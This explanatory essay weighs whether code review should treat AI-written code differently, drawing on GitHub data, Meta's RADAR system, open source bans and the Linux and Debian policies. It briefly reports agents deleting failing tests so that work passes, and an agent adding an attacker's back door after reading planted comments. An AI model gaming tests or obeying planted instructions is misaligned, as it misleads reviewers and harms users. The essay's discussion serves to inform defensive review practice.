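# Should code review treat AI-written and human-written code differently?

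## How code is reviewed before release, and what counts as AI-written

In code review, someone, usually not the author, examines a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the product. Teams use it to catch mistakes, but also to spread knowledge of the code, train newcomers and keep some control over what goes in. The practice developed around human authors. Bots have long made routine changes, such as raising the version number of a library, but people wrote the changes that required judgement, and a reviewer could ask them what they had meant.

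This has changed quickly with coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tools and can submit changes themselves. They usually submit a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository that awaits review before merging. The best measure of their spread is *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly activity report from GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the report shows that agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub said the increase began around June and mentioned better models, wider tooling and cloud execution, but did not attribute the increase to any one of them.

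The 40% is a share of pull requests, not lines of code, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. GitHub treats it as a floor because it covers only agents that the company could detect. It also doesn't measure how much of this work anyone accepted. A narrower count in AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked for agents named as co-authors in a million repositories of critical open source software, and found them on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. GitHub's figure had already reached 17% by March 2026, so the gap must come largely from which repositories and which traces of agents each count includes.

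Teams now have to decide whether to check a change more closely, less closely or differently because an AI wrote it. Any rule that does this relies on an authorship label, a mark that attributes a change to a human or an AI, such as an account name or a commit tag. Unequal scrutiny means checking changes more or less closely according to that label.

### From a developer's machine to users

Suppose an online shop wants to lock an account after five failed logins. A developer edits the code on her own machine and records the edits as a commit, a saved step in the project's history with a message, a date and an author's name. A signature can add cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key signed the commit. She uploads the commit and opens a pull request, which shows the old and new lines side by side.

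Automated tests then check, for example, that the sixth attempt fails, that ordinary logins still work and that the code follows the project's style. Next a reviewer reads the change, comments on it, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The reviewer may be a colleague, an AI system or both. Someone with permission then merges the change into the main copy of the code, and a build system turns that code into the program the shop will run. Release makes the program available to users.

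The review pipeline is all the people and automated checks that a change must pass before it is merged and released. Most of the debate about AI concerns the review of the source code. But even a careful source review can't protect users from later tampering with the build, which is one reason for SLSA, a specification that grades the controls on source code and builds.

### Where the author can make a difference

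A team can treat AI and human authors differently when deciding who may propose a change, who may approve it, how closely reviewers read it, and whether it may be merged without anyone reading it.

The bluntest control is to restrict who can propose changes. GitHub lets a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have write access (GitHub, 2026). Both settings apply equally to humans and AI, but a project swamped with agents' submissions can use either. A project can also accept a proposal but limit what it triggers. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that when Copilot, the company's own coding agent, pushes a change, the platform treats it like an outside contributor to an open source project and doesn't start the automated workflows until a person clicks a button. The click is required because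 those workflows may hold access tokens and other secrets that a bad change could expose. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive this step to save time if they accept the risk.

Approval rules have to settle whether a person who instructs an AI agent counts as an author of its code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a developer who asks Copilot for a change cannot give the required approval for it, so another reviewer must. GitHub also prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, so in effect it treats the person who gave the instruction as a kind of author. Under GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an approval from Copilot can count towards the required number, although the feature is off by default and administrators can limit it to certain files. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the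 human filter for AI-generated code* reported a stricter rule. Citing an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, it said that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, so the report illustrates what an approval rule based on authorship would look like but is poor evidence that a large company has adopted one.

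It is harder to set rules for how closely a reviewer should read. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* offers a checklist for agents' work. It tells reviewers to look for deleted or skipped tests, since an agent that cannot pass a test may remove it. They should also look for new helper functions that duplicate existing ones, and follow the most important logic from input to output. Yet GitHub's documentation says that Copilot's pull requests "deserve the same thorough review as any contribution". The two pieces of advice are compatible if an equally thorough review can mean putting the same effort into looking for different faults, but a team that wants a simple rule will have to choose which advice to emphasize.

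AI is often the only reviewer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and humans' pull requests within the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, AI alone had reviewed 58% of the agents' requests and 53% of the humans'. The gap was wider for purely human review, which accounted for 8% of the agents' requests and 25% of the humans'. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures understate human attention by an unknown amount. GitHub (2026) has since extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own agent.

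Meta merges some code changes without a human reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named RADAR that first sorts each change by whether a human or a bot wrote it. It then scores the risk, runs an AI reviewer and further checks on most of the remaining changes, and merges those that qualify, more than 331,000 so far. The default risk limits are stricter for humans. A human's change must be among the 5% with the lowest risk scores, while the limit for Meta's AI refactoring tool is the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the change comes from a vetted recipe with a strong safety record. These recipes cover narrow, repetitive jobs such as removing dead code, and a recipe that has caused a production incident in the past 60 days does not qualify. The looser limits are therefore based on a track record, and labelling a change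 as bot-written only helps Meta look that record up.

In other projects, human authors get code merged more easily, through habit more than policy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, examined five repositories in which almost all the agent pull requests came from one agent, Devin. It found that projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that no third party had approved, usually because the author pressed the merge button, but 12% of the agents' unapproved requests. When a third party had approved the change, the rates were 96% for humans and 95% for agents. In one project, crewAI, the same deletion merged under a human's name and stalled under a bot account. Someone may have read a change without approving it, but a process that looks neutral on paper can still give people a shortcut that agents don't get.

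### Degrees of AI involvement

All these rules assume that someone can say who wrote the code, but AI's role in writing it varies. Autocomplete does the least, finishing a line the developer has started and leaving no trace in the repository. A developer can also ask a chatbot for a whole function and paste it in. With a coding agent, she can describe a task and correct the agent as it edits several files, or leave it to work and return to a finished pull request. The most autonomous agents also choose the work. Meta's refactoring tool has a mode that finds problems on code-quality dashboards, creates the tasks, writes the changes and assigns the reviewers.

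Here, "AI-written code" means code whose text a model mostly produced, whether a person directed each step or an agent worked alone. Even under this definition, "who wrote it" can have more than one answer. In the login lock example, the developer decides on five attempts and a fifteen-minute wait. An agent drafts 120 lines in three files. She rewrites 30 of them, including the line that resets the counter, and commits the result under her own name. By volume, the code is three-quarters AI-written, but the design and the name on the commit are hers. If the counter turns out to reset whenever an attacker requests a new password, the flaw may be in her line, in the agent's code, or in how the two interact. A rule that sends "AI code" to a special queue would have to rely on one of these facts and ignore the others.

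Repository records show some of this mixing of human and AI work but miss much of it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests. Reviewers had added commits to 7.7% of them, and in another 7.7% the agent had revised its work after feedback. In 79.1% there was no visible sign of either. One or the other appeared in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Such a count would miss edits made before a pull request was opened, so the low Codex figure doesn't necessarily mean that its users were careless.

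The choice of who counts as the author can reverse a finding about how much review agents' code gets. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than humans' work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human pull requests.

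### Accidents, attacks and the people behind the code

Reviewers look for two kinds of security problem. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and its author usually put it there by accident. Malicious code is there to do harm. The code may be identical in both cases. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, distinguished the two by intention in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a change that made a program misbehave and said it would be called a bug if it were not deliberate. Because it was deliberate, he called it a Trojan horse.

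His example was the C compiler, the program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson altered it so that whenever it compiled the Unix login command, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that detected when the compiler was compiling itself and put both alterations into the new copy. After building and installing this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the compiler would still add them to every later copy of itself. A reviewer could then read all the source code for the compiler and the login command and find nothing wrong.

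Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from code that he cannot trust. The lecture's subtitle adds, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." This is a strong argument against relying on review alone, but a weaker guide to whom to trust, since the attacker in the story is Thompson himself, a respected author whose name would have reassured any reviewer. It is also unclear whom to trust when an agent has written the code. It could be the developer who gave the instruction or the company that trained the model, but possibly neither has read any of the code.

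Accidental and malicious flaws also call for different evidence. A team can measure how often honest authors make mistakes. If it inspects a thousand AI-written changes and a thousand human-written ones and finds twice as many vulnerabilities in the AI-written group, it has a reason to review that group more carefully, and the figure should roughly hold for next month's work if the tools and tasks stay similar. Attacks have no such stable rate, because attackers adapt to the review rule. A sensible attacker will submit under a human name if the team skims changes labelled as human, or try to pass as a trusted bot if the team approves that bot's changes with little review.

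GitHub's guide for reviewers warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a pull request description. If an automated workflow passes that text to a model and then runs the model's answer as a command, the attacker acts through a tool that an honest team installed.

There are three main positions on whether code review should treat AI-written and human-written code differently. The first is that AI-written code should face stricter review because it has different faults and arrives faster than people can read it. The second is that every change should meet the same standard, whatever tool produced it, and that a person should be accountable for it. The third is that the depth of review should depend on what a change could break and the evidence that comes with it, and little on who or what wrote it.

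## The case for reviewing AI-written code more strictly

Servo's maintainers ban AI-written contributions to the web browser engine. They say contributors use AI to produce "plausible-looking code" in bulk without understanding it, which takes up reviewers' limited time. They also argue that contributors must think about security as they write, because a browser has to withstand hostile websites, and that this is "something that we cannot trust an AI tool to do".

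Linebender, a group of projects in the programming language Rust, takes a more moderate position. Its maintainers accept that agents can produce high-quality code and don't want to ban it. But in their experience, people overestimate how well they understand an agent's work when the agent took much of the initiative. They conclude that code a contributor wrote and model-written code she only read "do not warrant the same level of scrutiny". This argument is harder to answer because it would still apply if models improved until agents made no more mistakes than people. An agent's code could still reach review without anyone having had to understand it.

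People who want stricter review of AI-written code disagree about the rules, because some of their arguments support a different checklist or a second approver, while others support limiting the volume of such code or banning it outright.

### Faults that look like good code

The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), explains why reviewers may miss a model's mistakes. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand will usually fail unless she understands it first, which Spinellis calls a control gate. Without this gate, when a model makes the change and the automated tests pass, nothing forces the reviewer to find out whether she understands the code. She has to judge her own understanding, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they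 understand devices such as can openers and sewing machines far better than they do.

Faults in AI-written code may also be harder to see. A reviewer who thinks differently from the author may notice mistakes the author made because they were overloaded, overconfident or working from an ambiguous specification. But a model generates text by choosing likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. People also trust automated systems too readily, accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking what the system left out. In the login lock example, an agent might write a tidy function that counts failed attempts, and a reviewer might approve it without asking what happens to the count after a password reset.

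The psychological evidence comes from studies of everyday devices and of automation in other fields, so it gives a reason to expect trouble in code review but doesn't measure it. Reviewers have always been able to approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague normally had to understand the change to write it. When an agent writes the code, there may be nobody who understands it.

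Spinellis advises reviewers to be "even more vigilant", which is a weak remedy if they can't tell when they have misunderstood something. A different checklist for AI-written code seems more useful. The maintainers of Spectrum (2026), an operating system project, ask contributors to mark substantial output from large language models (LLMs) because "humans and LLMs are prone to different kinds of mistakes". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the maintainers of Authelia, a login and access-control server, also ask to be told about AI use so that they can adjust their review, and cite studies of vulnerability rates as a reason.

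Reviewers have limited attention, so if they know that an agent wrote the code, they can first check for mistakes it may have made, such as deleting a failing test. Someone will have to keep the list of these mistakes up to date, since the next model may make different ones. Automated checks that are worth running on AI-written code are worth running on human code too, because they take little effort to run on everything.

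### Code that nobody can explain

A reviewer who finds a strange line in code a colleague wrote can ask the colleague why it is there. If an AI agent wrote code that keeps the count of failed logins in temporary memory, the developer who submitted it may know only that the tests passed. The agent can give a reason when asked, but it may have made up that reason afterward.

Some projects treat this loss of understanding as a harm in itself. Gedit Technology's *gedit 50.0 released* justifies the gedit text editor's ban by arguing that people come to understand code deeply by modifying it themselves. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* doesn't allow uses that risk "losing our shared social and technical understanding of the project".

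Human authors also forget their reasons or leave, and old projects contain many lines that nobody can explain. A record of the developer's instructions and the agent's replies might even preserve more than a colleague's memory. But it helps only if the project keeps it and somebody reads it, and a maintainer who has to fix an urgent fault would rather know the code already. The argument therefore supports requiring a person who understands a change to vouch for it before it is merged, and if the submitter can't, someone else must.

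GitHub's rule that a developer can't supply the required approval for a change she asked Copilot to make holds AI-written code to the same standard as human code, since human authors can't approve their own pull requests either. Without the rule, one person could request a change from Copilot, approve it and merge it with nobody else looking. With it, if a project requires one human approval, two people take part whether the first wrote the change or asked Copilot for it.

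Requiring a more experienced approver would make review stricter. Spinellis's argument would support this, since he thinks junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI-written code. Amazon reportedly introduced such a senior sign-off in March 2026. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the requirement appeared in a briefing note by the executive Dave Treadwell after the company's shopping site had been down for nearly six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

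Amazon denies having introduced the requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The note is reasonable evidence that a senior manager wanted the rule, but not that engineers ever had to follow it. If Amazon's account of the causes is correct, stricter review of AI-written code would not have prevented any of these outages.

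Amazon did confirm a different rule after a separate incident in its cloud business. The Stack reports that the company introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. As described, the rule is based on access to production, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

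### One blind spot in thousands of projects

When many developers use the same model, they may all receive the same mistake. Suppose a thousand projects each need a password reset function, and a developer working alone has a 1% chance of making a certain error. If the developers work independently, about ten projects will have the flaw, and it is extremely unlikely that even fifty will. Now suppose they all use one model, and there is a 1% chance that it always makes this error and a 99% chance that it never does. The expected number of flawed projects is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no project has the flaw and a 1% chance that all thousand do. If they all do, an attacker who finds the flaw in one project can exploit it in every other. Real models vary their answers and developers edit them, so real cases fall between these two extremes.

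Human developers also share blind spots because they learn from the same tutorials and copy the same examples, and one faulty library can expose every program that uses it. Once someone finds a repeated flaw, a scanner can search for the same pattern in every project. This helps little if an attacker reaches a project first, but it weakens the case for making every team read more closely. In the example, each project's own risk is 1% whether or not it uses the model. The model adds the risk that all the projects have the same flaw at once, which no single team can see from its own pull requests.

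The argument is more useful for deciding who should review the code. Suppose an agent leaves a serious flaw in five of every hundred changes, and a reviewer finds 80% of such flaws. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, one flawed change in a hundred gets through. If the reviewer is a model that misses exactly what the agent missed, all five do. This matters more now that GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval as one of those required. GitHub cancels that approval, as it would a person's, if someone pushes new commits afterwards, but this protects against late changes and not against errors that the agent and reviewer share. A team worried about shared errors should have a person, or at least a different model, review what the agent wrote.

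### Instructions planted by outsiders

An agent may read issue reports, comments and documentation as well as the developer's instructions, and an outsider may have written some of that text. Suppose a project has an open request for a login lock, and a stranger comments that accounts whose names begin with "test" must be exempt or the automated tests will fail. An agent might treat the comment as part of the specification and add the exemption. An honest developer could then submit a change that contains an attacker's back door.

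A person could fall for the same comment. The main difference is scale, because an attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can try it on every project that uses that agent. Teams can block some of these attempts before the agent writes anything. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that Copilot now acts on a pull request comment only if the comment mentions it by name and comes from someone with write access to the repository. GitHub presented the change as a response to user feedback, so that people could leave notes without Copilot treating them as commands, but it also makes it harder for strangers to give Copilot instructions. The restriction doesn't cover the other things an agent might read.

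Reading the code more closely may not help much with the text that still gets through, because the planted exemption looks like an ordinary requirement. A reviewer has to compare the change with what the team originally asked for and find out where any additions came from. GitHub also tells reviewers of Copilot's work to be especially alert to changes in the files that define automated workflows. Both checks can go on a checklist. The argument also supports restricting what an agent can read and do, which is a matter of permissions rather than of how strictly its code is reviewed.

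### More code than reviewers can read

Writing a patch used to take effort, which kept the number of patches down. *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026), a blog post defending one project's ban, argues that AI has removed this filter, because someone can now generate a superficially correct patch in 90 seconds for a project they have never used, while the reviewer still has to check it in full. The maintainers of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, warn in a policy that a single contributor with AI can easily "overwhelm the entire project's human review capacity" (quoted by thisago in *QubesOS and Whonix policy on LLM-generated patches*). Linebender's rule of thumb is that contributors shouldn't ask anyone to read something that takes longer to read than it took to create.

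But many careless human patches would be just as much trouble, so a project could limit the size or number of all submissions, whoever wrote them. A draft *LLVM AI tool policy*, for a widely used set of compiler tools, included such a limit. It asked new contributors to add no more than 150 lines of code, not counting tests, a number its author called "completely arbitrary". However, a general limit also restricts a newcomer who has spent three months on a large and careful patch. Supporters of a separate rule for AI would say that the time she put into the patch justifies the time needed to review it.

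Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that five Rust teams adopted rules on AI-written code for the project's main repository, and that these rules are not an official position on LLMs. Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* reports that an author must find a reviewer who agrees to look at AI-written code before submitting it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, the author must also test the change fully, the author and reviewer must both understand it, and it must be unlikely to break Rust's safety guarantees. An AI review cannot replace a human one. If AI-written changes exceed half of all merges in a six-week period, the project temporarily stops merging them.

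The agreement in advance is probably the most useful of these conditions, because it lets reviewers decide how much AI-written code they will read. The cap is less dependable because it can count only labelled changes, so undisclosed AI-written code could pass the halfway mark without triggering a pause.

### Bans, and who they catch

In principle, a ban saves the most reviewing time. In November 2026, Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans. Their terms differ. Servo excludes content from "large language models or other probabilistic tools" in code, documentation and comments, but its maintainers will consider proposals for particular tools. The policy of stb, a collection of small C libraries, is broader: "Do not use AI in any way, shape, or form". It also rules out bug reports that an AI has analysed. Under an earlier version, *AI AND LLM ARE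 FORBIDDEN*, contributors had to write their own reports in English "even if your English is bad".

Open Source Says No quotes a policy from Meilisearch, a search engine, that refuses AI-generated content only in "external contributions", so its own developers are free to use AI. Meilisearch accepted AI-assisted code for its JavaScript client if the contributor disclosed it, according to the client's guide, *Contributing*. Meilisearch therefore seems to object less to AI-written code itself than to receiving it from strangers. NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* (2026) requires humans to write all code and documentation, but lets people include an AI-generated fix in a bug or vulnerability report because it can help locate the problem.

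Licensing concerns are the best argument for a ban, because a reviewer can't resolve them by reading more carefully. Servo's maintainers say that models often reproduce copyrighted material word for word and that the law is uncertain. Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple hardware that Apple hasn't publicly documented, fears that a model could reproduce confidential Apple material. A dispute reported in LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) shows how unclear the law can be. Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, had long wanted to change its licence, but conditions on the original code prevented him. In 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the whole library and argued that this let him relicense it.

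People can copy code too, and projects have always relied on their word that they didn't. Servo, for example, asks every contributor to sign off that they accept the project's licence terms. But people usually know whether they copied a function they wrote themselves, and they usually can't know this about one a model wrote for them. This is a good reason to distrust their assurance that AI-written code wasn't copied, though a ban on such code also depends on their word that they didn't use AI.

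A ban on AI-written code catches only the contributors who admit to using AI, unless the project can detect such code another way. Redox OS, an operating system written in Rust, "does not accept contributions generated by LLMs", but its maintainers promise to close only content that is "clearly labelled as LLM-generated", according to the policy quoted in *Redox OS Draws a Line*. They also threaten to exclude anyone who tries to get round the rule. The maintainers of attrs, a Python library, concede in their *Generative AI / LLM Policy* that they can't realistically police how people write pull requests, yet they close any that name an LLM as co-author. A contributor could therefore get the same code considered by deleting one line from the commit message. During the debate over Servo's ban, one reviewer suggested allowing AI-generated content if the contributor had made reasonable efforts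 to check it, which would have removed this reason to hide AI use.

Defenders of these rules mostly accept that the rules can't be fully enforced. The Rust Project admits that many of its clauses are unenforceable and says it isn't trying to catch every violation. Its guide for reviewers says they have no duty to detect AI-written pull requests, but gives them wording for closing the obvious ones, such as those whose descriptions don't match the code. *Redox OS Draws a Line* also accepts that nobody can reliably detect AI use, but argues that a ban still lets maintainers reject the laziest submissions at once and shows newcomers what the project expects.

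This is a fair defence if the aim is to save time, because the laziest submissions are also the easiest to recognize. It is much weaker if the aim is security or clean licensing, since one well-disguised change can cause the harm. Qubes OS and another security project, Whonix, try to encourage disclosure instead. In the policies that thisago quotes, they accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, and a reviewer who suspects concealment can move the contribution down the queue or reject it. This gives contributors a reason to label AI-written code, provided that the label doesn't bring a worse penalty than staying silent. But reviewers can suspect the wrong person, and someone who wrote every line herself may then wait longer than a contributor who hid an agent's work well.

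## The case for one standard and an answerable human

A project that holds every change to the same standard doesn't have to guess who used an AI agent and hid it. Two of the largest open source projects, the Linux kernel and the Debian operating system, take roughly this position. Both let contributors use AI, but they expect the code to be as good as anyone else's and a person to answer for it.

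The position combines two claims. The first is that the same code is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. If a developer and an agent write the same 120 lines for the login lock, both versions will lock out the same customers and let in the same attackers. The second is that responsibility can't pass to a tool. If the lock fails, the shop can ask the developer to explain and repair it, and can stop trusting her with such work. A model can also produce an explanation and a repair, but it has no job or reputation to lose.

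Neither claim depends on the other. A team might think AI-written code is far riskier than human-written code and still want a person to answer for it. Another team might think the risks are equal and let an agent's changes merge with no person answerable for them, if they pass the tests.

### What a Linux contributor signs

The kernel had a way of naming a responsible person long before coding agents existed. Since 2004, contributors have had to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and address to each patch, a proposed change usually sent by email. By adding the line, they accept the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about where the code came from. A contributor certifies that she wrote the code and may submit it under the project's licence, that she adapted it from work whose licence allows this, or that she received it from someone who had certified the same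 thing. She also accepts that the record of her contribution is public.

The DCO deals with legal rights. A contributor could sign it truthfully for code that doesn't work or that she has never tested.

The Linux kernel's policy on AI adds a duty to review, which makes up for the attention that writing a patch by hand used to require. According to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026), the policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. The resulting document, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, appeared with Linux 7.0. Its current text says that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify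 the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, ensure it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

The current text also contains rules that apply only to AI. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it unless it is trivial, write a fix, check that the fix works and state what it couldn't test. It must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". The maintainers say they waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. These rules are compatible with one standard for the code, since a careful human would do the same work before contacting a maintainer. But they show that even a project committed to treating AI as a tool has found that some AI users' habits cause enough trouble to need separate instructions.

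### The end of the Assisted-by tag

Until autumn 2026 the policy also asked for an authorship label, a line beginning "Assisted-by" that named the AI tool and model version. Its stated purpose, in an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation, was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". Some maintainers had a more practical use for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the kernel's stable releases, wrote in July that he wanted to know when someone had used a large language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. He could ask anyone he suspected of leaving the label off, and anyone who lied would be to blame for it.

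Other developers thought the tag was useless. In a proposal that Pinchart (2026) replied to on the kernel's mailing list, Jeff Layton complained that many people ignored the rule, that the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the project was collecting the information. A compromise dropped the product names, leaving "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), who circulated this version, noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

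The compromise lasted a few months. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a late test version of Linux 7.3 carried the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. In October, kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. The policy no longer includes the tag.

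Separate guidelines on generated content still asked for disclosure when Pinchart replied to Layton, and Levin's proposal left them unchanged. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but prefer to read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. One participant in the July debate had argued that a cover letter leaves more room to explain what the model did.

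The reviewer therefore still has the information, but the project's permanent history no longer records it. LPAR objects that this will make it hard to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect. That is a loss for anyone who wants to compare error rates, although so many people left the tag off that it would have been a poor basis for the comparison.

### Debian's vote

Debian's developers voted on the question in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight options. The strictest would have amended the Social Contract, the project's statement of its basic commitments, to ban AI-assisted contributions. Another was a request that contributors avoid large language models where practical because of the damage to the climate. Voters ranked the options, and the winner beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons.

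Debian's winning text, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributions must meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance however people make them, and AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules" beyond those standards. Contributors should understand, review and test what a model gives them, and they remain accountable for it. Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't require it.

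Debian (2026) counted 425 votes from an electorate of 1,045 developers. The ban needed a 3-to-1 majority over "None of the above" but lost to it by 257 to 144. The winning option's closest contest, which it won by 203 to 148, was against an option with similar duties under which contributors should also disclose substantial AI assistance. This result suggests that a large minority wanted a firmer rule, although the vote wasn't only about disclosure, because the losing option also included an instruction for contributors to check the terms of their AI tools.

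Some voters also opposed a single standard. An option to refuse AI output as a direct contribution, while allowing people to use AI for research and criticism, beat "None of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winning option by 251 to 139.

### Why people who agree still argue about disclosure

*What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, November 2026) introduces a guide from the software company Red Hat that puts human accountability ahead of bans on particular AI tools. But accountability alone doesn't settle whether the person responsible should have to disclose using AI.

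*Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that any project can copy, lets contributors work however they like on their own machines, but they must test their code, understand every part of it and be able to explain it line by line. They may not add notes about AI tools, and the project may automatically close a submission that contains one. The stated reason is that disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why a project should reject an acceptable contribution for including a disclosure.

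The template also excludes submissions from agents, requires contributors to affirm that they wrote everything themselves, and lets maintainers close any submission they suspect a model wrote. Like the bans that close only code labelled as AI-written, it rewards contributors who don't disclose that they used AI. Despite its name, the template is closer to a ban on visible AI use than to one standard for all code.

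People also want disclosure for different reasons. One of Debian's losing options described disclosure as a courtesy to people who would rather not deal with AI-assisted work, and added that it shouldn't imply different technical standards. A courtesy can be voluntary, but a maintainer like Kroah-Hartman, who uses the information to decide how to read a patch, needs it every time. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* supports his view, saying that knowing which parts came from tools helps protect reviewers' scarce time. Dave Hansen, who submitted the guidelines, said that they contained no fundamentally new rules and that the kernel already asked researchers to disclose the tools they used to find problems.

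Konstantin Ryabitsev cited precedent against the disclosure tag that Gilbert (2025) had proposed, noting that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without asking anyone to label them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, went further in October 2026. Pinchart had argued that the project needed clear expectations about AI use even if some contributors ignored them. According to Linuxiac, Torvalds replied that the kernel wouldn't make "stupid rules" against tools, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers so that developers would have to prove their understanding by writing assembly code.

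This is a better argument against bans than against disclosure, since a tag doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks. A compiler translates a program the developer has already written and normally preserves what it does, but an agent has to fill in whatever her request left out, such as what happens to the count of failed logins after a password reset. She can't answer for that decision until she knows the agent made it.

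### What the reviewer can't see

Identical code carries identical risk, but a reviewer rarely knows everything a piece of code will do. She reads the lines, looks at the test results and infers the rest. The author's competence is evidence about the part she hasn't checked.

Suppose a careful author leaves a serious flaw in 2% of her changes and a careless one in 10%. A reviewer finds 70% of the flaws in either author's work and never rejects a sound change. If *p* is the share of an author's changes that are flawed and *d* is the share of flaws that the reviewer finds, the chance that an approved change is still flawed is

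*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

This comes to about 0.6% for the careful author and 3.2% for the careless one. To bring the careless author's figure down to 0.6%, the reviewer would have to find about 94% of the flaws. "One standard" can therefore mean checking both authors' code equally, which leaves more risk in the careless author's changes, or checking the careless author's code more closely so that the remaining risk is the same. People who say that all code must meet the same standard often don't say which they mean.

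Defenders of one standard can reply that the example is about careful and careless authors, and that an AI label is a crude way to tell them apart. An expert who thoroughly checks her agent's work may be more careful than a beginner who types every line. Naming a human helps because maintainers can look at how that person's earlier patches turned out.

However, that record may not carry over to a new way of working. A developer who makes few mistakes when she writes code may miss many when she reviews an agent's code. Maintainers who rely on her record therefore have a reason to ask whether she used AI, even if they have no prejudice against it.

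A plain "LLM" tag gives reviewers little information. Ryabitsev had instructed his agent to record whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests. Another developer proposed notes describing the LLM's role, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026), replying to that suggestion, preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let the maintainers of each part of the kernel ask for what they needed. This would suit reviewers who use the information, but contributors would have to learn several sets of rules.

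### Signing without reading

A sign-off looks the same whether or not the signer has read the code, and an agent with access to a developer's account could add one itself. It's FOSS concluded that the success of the kernel's policy would depend on how seriously people took the duty to review.

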